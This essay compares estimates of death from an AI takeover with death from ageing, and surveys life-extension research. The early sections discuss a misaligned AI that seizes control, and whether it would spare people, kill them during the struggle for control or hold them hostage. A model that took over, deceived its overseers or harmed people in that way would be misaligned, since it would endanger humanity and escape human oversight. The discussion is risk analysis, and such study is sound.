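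A takeover would be some evidence that the AI had been pretending. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research notes makes a similar objection, that if alignment had gone well enough for the AI to care about people for their own sake, it would probably have prevented the takeover too. This reader gives at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the AI would care even a little, counting any hope of trade with aliens. The objection is strong but not conclusive. Human conquerors have often wanted to rule people without wanting them dead, and an AI could likewise care more about control than about respecting human wishes and still prefer that people live.

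#### Bargains and races

Even an AI that didn't care about people might let them live if it gained from doing so. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky points out that the law doesn't show that trading with people is more profitable than taking their land. Horses went to glue factories after the car arrived because their work was worth less than their hay. Human work would probably be worth even less to a superintelligence.

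Greenblatt also hopes that a misaligned AI might keep humans alive in exchange for something from another party. The AI might meet aliens who would reward it for having done so. It might also make an "acausal" trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want because each predicts that the other will do the same. Bostrom leaves aliens and trade between superintelligences out of his paper as "arcane" considerations. That is sensible in a policy calculation, since nobody has ever detected such a trading partner.

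In some situations, an AI's slight concern for people would also not help them. An AI might kill people while fighting for control because doing so made it more likely to win. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI is relatively weak, since a stronger one could win without killing people. Several AIs might also race one another to expand. They would lose almost nothing if they all waited a month, but one that waited alone could be ruined. An AI might also never get round to saving people, as human organisations rarely get round to very small priorities.

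Grace notes that an impatient AI, one with short-term goals, has little reason to take over the universe, just as someone who wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time raising money for chess lessons. Greenblatt agrees that impatience makes a takeover less likely. But if an impatient AI did take over, it would lose far more by its own standards from a month's delay than a patient one would, so it would be less willing to wait for people's sake.

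#### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research put the chance of human extinction after a takeover at about 25 per cent, and the share of living people who would die at about 50 per cent on average. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about 20 per cent likely that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. That gives 0.85 × 0.80, or roughly a 70 per cent chance that a slight motive exists and works. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at these chances of extinction:

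- 15 per cent from industrial expansion
- 4 per cent from an AI that actively wants people dead or wants to do something equivalent to them
- 5 per cent from the struggle for control, if expansion hasn't already caused extinction

Many people could die even if humanity survives. Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die in that case. With a 25 per cent chance of extinction, the expected share of people who die is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35%, or about 51 per cent.

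He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, and the 85 per cent figure warrants the most caution. It combines the AI's own concern for people with payments from the undetected buyers. Someone who accepts the rest of his reasoning but, like the sceptical reader, gives the motive at most a 15 per cent chance would expect expansion to kill most people. Nobody can tell from present evidence which estimate is right, because nobody has observed what a system does once it no longer needs people.

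### What the estimates mean for one person

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of a takeover, and that half of humanity is expected to die if it happens. If everyone is equally exposed, each person's chance of dying in the takeover is 0.40 × 0.50, or 20 per cent. This figure is the same whether the takeover would certainly kill half of humanity or would have an even chance of killing everyone or no one, but humanity would survive the first case and might not survive the second. With Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance of extinction after a takeover, the overall chance of extinction in this example is 10 per cent.

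The same beliefs therefore give a 40 per cent chance that humanity loses control, a 20 per cent chance that a given person is killed, and a 10 per cent chance that humanity dies out. People use "P(doom)" for all three. A calculation about personal survival should use the 20 per cent figure, since using 40 per cent would double the estimated risk and using 10 per cent would halve it.

The person in the example has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, but a lower chance of a much longer life. There is no takeover in 60 per cent of cases, and suppose that everyone then gets a much longer life. The person survives a takeover in another 20 per cent of cases. If a quarter of those cases also lead to a much longer life, that adds 5 percentage points, for a total of 65 per cent.

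An AI that wanted humanity to continue might still not extend the survivors' lives, because a species can survive while its members die. A wildlife reserve can look after its elephants well without curing any of them of old age, since calves replace the ones that die. But an AI that cared about what individual people want could supply life-extending medicine using almost none of its resources. It might also offer to turn people into digital copies, which wouldn't age. Greenblatt counts this as survival if the person consents or would accept it on reflection, and otherwise as death.

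### Lives worse than death

Some readers of Bostrom's paper object that it leaves out outcomes worse than extinction. In his basic model, a failed launch kills everyone at once, and every year of life has positive value. But an AI that nearly shared human values, or one that obeyed a cruel ruler, might keep people alive in conditions so bad that they would rather die.

One reader thinks such outcomes are typical of near-misses, because powerful people enjoy feeling dominant and the powerless could not resist them. Another answers that it probably depends on whether the powerful are sadistic or mostly selfish, since selfish people will help the poor when it costs them almost nothing. Rulers may well differ in this, so a lot depends on how many people hold such power and whether they restrain one another. Greenblatt thinks a misaligned AI is unlikely to take an active interest in harming people,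 though he mentions that one might mistreat them to threaten some other power. Humans would be worth taking hostage because distant buyers might pay to keep them alive.

Even a small chance of such lives can reverse a calculation. Measure outcomes in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by how good they are, and count death as zero. Let *s* be the chance of a long, good life worth *G*, and *b* the chance of a bad one that is as bad as *B* QALYs are good. If life without superintelligence is worth *N*, launching beats never launching when

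*s* × *G* − *b* × *B* > *N*

When death is the worst case, *b* is zero, and the most anyone can lose is *N*. Bostrom's figures are 1,400 years of life after a success and 40 years without superintelligence. If every good year counts as one QALY, a 10 per cent chance of success is worth 140 QALYs, compared with 40 without superintelligence. The launch therefore looks worthwhile even if everyone dies in the other 90 per cent of cases.

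Now suppose that people die in only 82 per cent of cases, and that in the other 8 per cent they live for 1,400 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good. This subtracts 112 QALYs and leaves 28, so launching is now worse than never launching, which gives 40, even though the chance of extinction has fallen. If each of those years were ten times as bad, a 0.8 per cent chance of such lives would subtract as much. The loss is this large because the medicine that would prolong good lives would also prolong bad ones. If the bad lives lasted only 40 years, at the original level of misery, they would subtract just 3 QALYs, and launching would still be much better than never launching.

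Terrible lives exist without AGI too, and a complete calculation would lower *N* to account for them, but at present those lives end within decades. *b* is harder to estimate, and it could rise while the danger of extinction falls. If a few more years of research turned lethal systems into nearly aligned ones, a short delay could make things worse, though a longer one might remove both dangers.

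## What it means to call misalignment the dominant risk

How long a delay is worth having depends on which danger is greater, and people who favour waiting often call misalignment the dominant one. They may mean any of three things:

- Misaligned AI is the likeliest cause of human extinction.
- Misalignment is the worst of the risks from AI.
- A given person is likelier to die because of misaligned AI than of ageing or disease.

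Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose extinction this century is very unlikely, but misaligned AI accounts for most of the risk. An AI-backed dictatorship might still be a much greater danger, and nearly everyone would still die of ordinary causes. Or suppose misalignment is the worst danger from AI, but AI as a whole is less likely to end humanity than viruses people can engineer without it. Ordinary disease could again kill far more people than either.

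The last claim can be true even if the others are false. If there is a 4 per cent chance that a misaligned system kills half of humanity within ten years and leaves the rest alive, a 20-year-old has a 2 per cent chance of dying that way, which is higher than his chance of dying of disease in those years. But humanity survives in this case, so another cause of extinction may be more likely, and a permanent dictatorship may be a worse prospect than the takeover.

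### The likeliest cause of extinction

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known comparison in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Two years later the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, argued over similar questions for several months. Rose Hadshar and the institute (2023) set Ord's figures beside the superforecasters' medians:

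| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: over 10% of people dead within five years, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 9.05% |

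Ord's figure for AI is 26 times the superforecasters', partly because his covers existential catastrophes that leave people alive. Both still rank AI as the most likely cause of extinction. The 29 AI experts in the tournament who answered this question gave a median of 3 per cent. In the last column, however, nuclear war ranks above AI. It could easily kill a tenth of humanity, but it would have to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive to count as extinction in the tournament.

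More recent figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, the 1,321 researchers who answered this wording gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The group repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the median had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

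The group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The answers also predate the Hugging Face incident by a year and a half.

In a newer survey, run in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates for two cases. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 is 2 per cent. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the chance is 10 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributes about 30 per cent of the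 total danger to AI in the first case and about 67 per cent in the second, so AI's share depends heavily on whether something like AGI arrives soon.

These surveys support a claim about the risk from AI in general, which includes more than misaligned AI. The plague in Smith's scenario would count as an AI risk, even though the AI in it is obedient. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, did ask about the cause, but he asked 241 AI models. Their median estimate of the risk was 10 per cent, and 88 per cent of their answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. Kauk thinks the models probably echo human writing, including published surveys, so their answers are better evidence of what people have written than of what will happen.

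#### What laboratory staff have said

Some people who work on the technology give much higher figures than the median researcher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from September. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

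These people know a lot about current systems, but they are not a representative sample of any group. Irving's figure comes from interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 per cent. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety researchers are over-represented. People worried about extinction are more likely to go into safety research. The interviewees may be right, but their estimates can't be taken as the opinion of the laboratories.

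### Why the answers differ so much

Kauk notes that the middle 90 per cent of answers in the 2023 survey ran from 0 to 70 per cent. A minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16 per cent, far above the median of 5 per cent, so both figures were fair descriptions of the same data.

The surveys disagree partly because they asked different questions. AI Impacts counts permanent disempowerment and sets no deadline, while the tournament counted only extinction by 2100. Suppose someone puts the probability of a permanent AI takeover at 10 per cent and accepts Greenblatt's estimate that a quarter of takeovers end in extinction. She should answer 10 per cent to AI Impacts and at most 2.5 per cent to the tournament, which is close to what the tournament's AI experts said.

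The format of the answer can affect estimates even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 per cent. When it asked for odds of one in some number, and showed different examples, the median was about 1 in 15 million. Most people evidently have no settled figure in mind, so their answers depend on how the question is asked. AI experts have thought about the risk more, but nobody knows how much less this affects their answers.

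Who answers also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, a Harvard audience's answers to a question adapted from AI Impacts averaged 50.5 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI and extinction. The organisers had also added a phrase about AI development being "unimpeded", which may have pushed the answers up.

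Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI exists by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Hadshar and the institute report that the teams argued about whether AI could kill everybody, given how many people live in remote places, and whether it would have any reason to. Agreeing on a date doesn't settle these questions, which are the disputes over resistance and motive behind the argument that misaligned superintelligence would be lethal.

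The two groups' forecasting records so far do not settle the disagreement. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions to be resolved. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This counts against the superforecasters' scepticism about AI progress, but someone who underestimates AI progress could still be right that AI won't kill everyone. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

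### The worst of the risks from AI

More researchers worry about AI's misuse and social harms than about misalignment. Portfolio reports that in AI Impacts' latest survey, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern. Between 69 and 72 per cent said the same of authoritarian control, growing inequality and dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, most also saw the main dangers in how people use AI and how its spread affects society.

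*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks anonymously over three rounds, and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasoning. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power and false information. Dangerous capabilities would make a misaligned system more harmful, but they would also make an obedient system more harmful in a criminal's hands. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the top three concerns of 26.8 per cent of the experts, and centralised power was among those of 23.5 per cent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

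None of this shows that misalignment is a smaller risk in the sense that matters for when to build superintelligence. The 272 experts counted a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and looked only five years ahead. A 50 per cent chance of an event that kills a million people means 500,000 expected deaths, while a 1 per cent chance of one that kills all 8 billion means 80 million, even though the first event is far more likely. Someone who ranks risks by expected deaths will therefore rank misalignment high even at a low probability, provided they trust that probability.

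Misuse has a limit that misalignment may lack, because most people who want to do harm also want survivors they can rule, rob or convert. Smith's teenager is frightening because some people don't. Concentrated power leaves people alive, but it could be as permanent as extinction, and it isn't far-fetched. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees about a 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That would still be far less extreme than one ruler controlling the world forever, and authoritarian governments can fall.

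People could also lose their influence gradually, without a takeover. A company might replace its managers with AI because its competitors have, an army might then do the same with its officers, and eventually a government might be unable to function without systems nobody understands. Each system may do exactly what its owner asked, and so could pass a test for alignment. People would still have lost control of their future, and AI Impacts' phrase about disempowerment would cover that outcome. Solving alignment first would not prevent this, though it might give people advisers they could trust while they tried to prevent it.

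Whether misalignment is the worst of these risks depends on the measure. It is the strongest candidate for the risk most likely to kill everyone. But concentrated power and the gradual loss of human influence are also strong candidates for the risk most likely to cause a bad and lasting future, and a delay devoted only to technical alignment would leave both in place.

### Death from AI and death from ordinary causes

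For one person, the comparison can start from a life table, which shows how many of 100,000 newborns would still be alive at each age if a given year's death rates never changed. Write *l(x)* for the number alive at age *x*. The chance that someone aged *x* dies within ten years is then

1 − *l(x + 10)* / *l(x)*

In the United States life table for 2023, roughly nine in ten of those alive at 57 are still alive at 67, so a 57-year-old's ten-year chance of death is about 10 per cent. The same calculation for two other levels of risk gives these rounded ages:

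| Assumed chance that misaligned AI kills a person within ten years | Age at which ordinary causes are equally dangerous |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 19 |
| 10% | about 57 |
| 30% | about 72 |

Only people younger than the age shown have more to fear from AI than from ordinary causes over those ten years. Men reach each level of ordinary risk some years earlier than women. At 19 the table also understates the case for worrying about AI, because most Americans who die that young die of accidents, overdoses and violence rather than disease.

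Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous AI is but disagree about whether it is the greatest danger they face. A 40-year-old has about a 3 per cent chance of dying within ten years, and a 70-year-old about 25 per cent. If the risk from AI is between those figures, it exceeds the risk from other causes of death for the younger person but not for the older one, so their interests in the launch date differ.

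The figure for AI must also be a personal chance of death over the same ten years. Hubinger's estimate can be used directly because extinction kills everyone. At just over 10 per cent, it makes AI the greater danger for most people under about 57. AI Impacts' median of 10 per cent needs adjusting because it includes disempowerment and has no deadline. If half of humanity would die in such an event, as Greenblatt expects after a takeover, and the danger is spread evenly over thirty years, the risk of death per decade is about 1.7 per cent. AI is then the greater danger only for people younger than their late twenties.

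Whether misalignment is the dominant risk also depends on the period considered. If the danger from AI is 10 per cent in the coming decade and then passes, a 20-year-old is about nine times as likely to die that decade from AI as from anything else. But without radical life extension, ordinary causes will kill him in the other 90 per cent of cases, most likely in old age. Over his whole life, ageing and disease are more likely to kill him than AI is, unless his chance of dying from AI is around a half or more. Both comparisons are correct, though the first favours people who want to wait and the second favours Bostrom. The two sides disagree about how much it matters that a death from AI would come sixty years earlier.

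### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Sceptics think this arithmetic has no empirical basis, because a life table summarises millions of actual deaths, while nobody has ever observed a superintelligence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that a survey question about extinction promotes the idea it is supposed to measure. The one-in-15-million answer makes this criticism hard to dismiss. Even Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, told the BBC in September that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He added that 10 per cent within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate".

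A decision about whether to launch depends on some estimate of the risk, even if nobody states it, because a government that permits or forbids a launch is acting on a judgment about whether the risk is low enough. But the estimate doesn't have to be precise. A 40-year-old who wants to know whether AI or ordinary death is the greater danger over the next ten years only has to judge whether the risk from AI is above 3 per cent, his risk of ordinary death. If he is sure that the risk from AI is somewhere between 5 and 50 per cent, he can conclude that AI is the greater danger.

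The sceptics' point is strongest when the range of estimates includes the threshold, as it often does here. In 2022 the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million. Williams's estimate of 70 per cent within three years is 700,000 times as high. Williams assumed that nobody regulates or slows AI down, and he had seen four more years of progress, but these differences come nowhere near explaining the gap. No age in any life table has a death rate safely outside a range that wide. Someone who wants to narrow the range will learn more from asking which premises of the argument for lethality they accept than from averaging other people's estimates.

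## Radical life extension and how far medicine has come without advanced AI

Deaths from ordinary causes are much easier to predict than deaths from AI because they follow a very regular pattern. Two centuries ago the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that an adult's mortality hazard rises exponentially with age. *Hacking Aging* gives a doubling time of about eight years, while *The rate by which mortality increase with age is the same* gives six to seven. As a formula, the hazard at age *x* is

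μ(*x*) = α*e*^(β*x*)

α sets the level of the hazard and β sets how fast it rises. A doubling time of eight years makes β about 0.087, so the risk rises by roughly 9 per cent each year. Someone with a 0.1 per cent chance of dying in the year after turning 30 would have a 1.6 per cent chance at 62 and 26 per cent at 94.

People who want medicine to give them more time may be hoping for any of four things:

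- Longer healthy life: illness and frailty start later, even if death doesn't.
- Slower ageing: the hazard keeps rising but takes longer to double.
- Reversed ageing: a treatment returns the body to an earlier state, and it then ages again at the usual speed.
- Indefinite life: the hazard stops rising, so no age is the limit, though accidents and infections still kill people.

The table follows the same 30-year-old in each case.

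| | Yearly risk at 62 | At 94 | At 126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1.6% | 26% | Almost nobody is left |
| Longer healthy life only | 1.6% | 26% | Almost nobody is left |
| Slower ageing from 30 (doubling every 16 years) | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| Ageing reversed once, at 62, to the state of a 30-year-old | 0.1% | 1.6% | 26% |
| No ageing after 30 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A single reversal gives this person 32 more years. To live for centuries, she would need either her risk of death to stop rising with age or another reversal every few decades.

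Death rates alone can't always show which of these a treatment has achieved. In some long-lived strains of the worm *C. elegans*, the death rate rises unusually slowly with age, which looks like slower ageing. *Slowed Gompertzian ageing in long-lived C. elegans results from expansion of decrepitude* finds that these worms spend longer in a decrepit state. A drug that did this to people would mostly add years of poor health.

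### Why curing one disease adds only a few years

Halving the risk of death at every age would give everyone the risk of a person eight years younger, adding about eight years to life expectancy. Cancer causes roughly one death in six worldwide. If that share were the same at every age, a complete cure would cut the risk of death by a sixth and add 8 × log₂(6/5), or about 2.1 years. *Extracellular Matrix Dynamics as an Emerging yet Understudied Hallmark of Aging* cites a projection of about 2.2 years.

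The gain is small because the people the cure saves are still old and soon die of something else. *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death* found that, in 2020 data, deaths from heart disease and from cancer both rose by about 10 per cent with each year of age. Even a medicine that prevented nine in ten deaths at every age would add only about 27 years of life if the remaining risk of death kept doubling as people aged.

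Diseases also seem to change the level of the hazard but not its slope. *The rate by which mortality increase with age is the same* reports that long-term survivors of a heart attack or diabetes die at about the rate of people five to seven years older, but that their risk grows no faster than anyone else's. Some demographers suspect that nothing can change the slope. *Biodemography of Aging, Celebrating James W. Vaupel, PhD* (Christensen, 2023) summarises comparisons of several primate populations, which suggest that life expectancy can keep improving but that we probably can't slow ageing.

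That is evidence about what has happened to primates so far, and none of them had a drug aimed at ageing. *Hacking Aging* points out that no law of nature requires the hazard to rise exponentially, and that it can rise very slowly, stay level for long periods or fall with age. So a body that doesn't age is biologically possible, but nobody knows how to turn a human body into one.

### Where the 1,400 years come from

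Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is what the formula gives when β is zero. If the hazard stays at 0.07 per cent a year, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−0.0007*t*), and the average lifespan is about 1,430 years. Few people would die near that age. About 7 per cent would die in the first century and half within 990 years, while one in ten would live more than 3,300 years and raise the average.

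The result depends heavily on whose death rate is held constant. Bostrom uses an annual rate of 0.07 per cent, from a range of 0.05 to 0.08 per cent for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries. The ends of that range give life expectancies of 2,000 and 1,250 years. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar calculation using Swiss death rates. Half the population would survive for 1,992 years at the death rate of a 20-year-old, and for 10,395 years at that of an 8-year-old. At the death rate of a 110-year-old, half would die within a year.

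These numbers are how long people would live on average if medicine held everyone's risk of death at a given level for thousands of years. They are not forecasts, because they are not evidence that medicine can do this. They are also based on the world getting no more dangerous. If wars and other disasters added a 0.1 per cent risk of death each year, Bostrom's 1,400 years would fall to about 590.

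Bostrom thinks his figure is low because a superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* quotes him calling it "a quite conservative lower bound", but adds that he has presented no clinical evidence that such lives are achievable. His description is fair if the treatments address all of ageing, but much less so if they address only most of it.

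Efimov and colleagues estimated how long people would live if medicine had fixed every cause of ageing except somatic mutations, the random errors that build up in the DNA of body cells over a lifetime. Their model counts an organ as dead once it has lost a certain share of its cells, and a person as dead once a vital organ fails. The liver would last for thousands of years because it grows new cells, but the brain and heart barely replace theirs and would fail much sooner. The median lifespan would therefore be between 146 and 194 years, down from 1,759 years if people simply kept a Swiss 30-year-old's risk of death for life.

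This limit isn't absolute, because the model leaves out replacing cells on a massive scale and copying minds into computers. Efimov and colleagues call these methods extravagant, but many people who expect superintelligence take them seriously. The model does show that leaving one kind of damage unrepaired could eliminate nine-tenths of the potential gain in lifespan.

### Escape velocity

Nobody would need to receive all these treatments at once. De Grey (2004), a biologist and leading advocate of anti-ageing research, argued in *Escape Velocity* that medicine only has to improve fast enough to stay ahead of each patient's ageing. A person's risk of dying rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. If medicine lowers the risk at every age by 10 per cent in the same year, the two changes cancel out. If it does better than that, the person's remaining life expectancy grows as they get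 older. De Grey called this rate of improvement "actuarial escape velocity", though most people now call it "longevity escape velocity".

He thought a first generation of therapies that extended healthy life by 30 per cent would be enough to start the process, because it would give its users another twenty years while researchers developed the second generation. People who got the first therapies just in time would probably live no more than 20 to 30 years longer than their parents and would be frail for many years, while people slightly younger would never become that frail. This reasoning led to his best-known claim, that the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

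De Grey expected effective rejuvenation therapy for humans to take at least 25 years, and possibly 100. He was more confident about mice, and thought that with perhaps $100 million a year, researchers would very probably learn within ten years to triple the remaining lives of mice that had already lived two-thirds of a normal lifespan. More than twenty years later, nobody has reported this result, though the research never received steady funding on that scale either.

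The futurist Ray Kurzweil has been less careful in his predictions. In 2009 he claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of 40. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical book chapter, notes that this doesn't seem to have happened. At a festival in 2024 he said that by 2029 a diligent person would get back a full year of life for every year that passed. Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* gives his range as 2029 to 2035, and Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever?* (2026) gives his date as 2032. Kurzweil expects AI to solve ageing, so his predictions are as much about AI as about medicine, and they offer little comfort to anyone who hopes for radical life extension without it.

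#### The slowdown in life expectancy

The trend in life expectancy counts against de Grey and Kurzweil. In a 2024 study of some of the world's longest-lived populations from 1990 to 2019, the public-health researcher S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues concluded that radical life extension in this century is implausible. Average life expectancy had risen, but more and more slowly, and Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) notes that the maximum lifespan hadn't changed. Olshansky's team thought it would be optimistic to expect more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men in any generation to reach 100 in most countries.

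Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible* (2024) also reports the team's estimate that raising male life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require the death rate at every age to fall by 9.5 per cent. That agrees well with the eight-year doubling rule. For women to go from 88 to 89, the team estimates a fall of 20.3 per cent, more than twice what the rule implies. Escape velocity would require death rates to fall by about 10 per cent every year.

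Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. In the best-performing countries, it rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. Six forecasting methods put the gain for people born between 1939 and 2000 at only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and none of those generations is forecast to live to 100 on average.

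More than half of this slowdown comes from deaths under the age of five, which are now so rare in rich countries that preventing more of them would add little to life expectancy. In Switzerland, deaths after 60 account for just 5 per cent of the slowdown. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that progress against the diseases of old age has stalled. But future gains will have to come almost entirely from older people, and preventing a death at an older age adds fewer years.

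*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) gives a more hopeful reading. Life expectancy is still climbing in regions such as northern Italy, northern Spain and Switzerland. In the 1960s many people also thought progress was over, because medicine had nearly eliminated the main infectious diseases, but better prevention and treatment of heart disease then brought large new gains. Researchers have proposed upper limits to human life several times, and people have lived past those limits.

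These are good reasons to expect further gains of the familiar kind, but not gains of centuries. The better argument for centuries is that past trends are weak evidence about a new kind of medicine. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* makes this argument in reply to Olshansky, saying that doctors have so far treated the symptoms of ageing and are only now starting on its causes. Olshansky's team also says that drugs which slow biological ageing could raise the share of people who reach 100 above its proposed limit. The dispute is therefore about whether such drugs exist or are close.

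### What works in animals

Treatments that lengthen life exist for animals. Silencing one gene can nearly double a worm's life, as *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* recounts, and eating much less lengthens life in nearly every species researchers have tried. The most reliable drug in mice is rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients to prevent organ rejection. In 2009 three American laboratories reported giving it to mice that were 600 days old, well into middle age. The age by which nine in ten of the mice had died rose by 14 per cent in females and 9 per cent in males. Other researchers clear out senescent cells, which have stopped working properly and send out signals that inflame the cells around them.

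These percentages probably don't carry over to people. De Grey himself argued that hunger adds proportionally less life in long-lived species, and that the absolute gain may be about the same in all of them. A mouse lives two or three years, so a 20 per cent gain is about six months. The same percentage would give people about sixteen extra years, but if de Grey is right about hunger, they would gain little more than six months.

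Partial cellular reprogramming is the most ambitious of the current approaches because it aims to reverse ageing rather than slow it. Biologists can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell by switching on a few genes. A fully reprogrammed cell loses its specialised identity and may form a tumour, so researchers switch the genes on only briefly or use only some of them, hoping to make the cell younger while it remains a skin cell or a nerve cell. In a 2024 experiment on very old mice, aged 124 weeks, this raised the median remaining lifespan by 109 per cent, from about nine weeks in untreated mice to about eighteen in treated ones.

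The first human trial is much narrower. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the company Life Biosciences to test a reprogramming treatment in people with glaucoma or another disease of the optic nerve. The eye is a sensible place to begin because it is small and fairly isolated from the rest of the body. Success would show that reprogramming can help one damaged tissue, but researchers would still have to do the same safely in trillions of cells of many different kinds. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, which has a cancer biologist among its authors, questions whether this or any other prominent proposal will let people live as long as they like. It argues that the body is so interconnected that interfering with ageing is likely to have harmful side effects.

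Nobody has yet shown that any treatment slows ageing in humans. Olshansky told Scientific American that efforts to slow ageing have so far failed, and the advocates at Fight Aging! concede that nothing has reached patients widely. Efimov and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that real longevity therapies "are yet to appear". Proving that a treatment works would also take a long time. A mouse experiment takes two or three years, but a trial that waited for healthy 50-year-olds to die would take decades. Scientists still lack a reliable test that could show sooner whether someone is ageing more slowly.

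### Preserving the dying

Cryonics tries to keep a person's body or brain intact after death until future medicine can repair it, and does not treat ageing itself. Staff replace much of the water in the body with chemicals that limit ice damage, then cool it to −196 °C. A newer method first uses preservative chemicals to fix the brain's structure in place. Very few people have chosen cryonics. Centauri Dreams' *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?* (2024) counts a little over 200 at Alcor and about 200 at the Cryonics Institute, the two organisations it names. Their combined total is about the number of people who die worldwide every three and a half minutes.

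The scientific case for brain preservation rests on how brains store memories. Neurons stop firing under deep anaesthesia or extreme cold, yet patients wake up as the same people, so long-term memory and personality can't depend on continuous activity. Both seem to be stored mostly in the pattern of connections between neurons, which survives for a while after the heart stops. The essay *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* reports surveys in which neuroscientists gave a median 40 per cent chance that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories. Doctors typically gave a 25 per cent chance that a well-preserved patient could ever be revived, though no one has yet revived a preserved person or mouse. The writer helped run the surveys and favours preservation.

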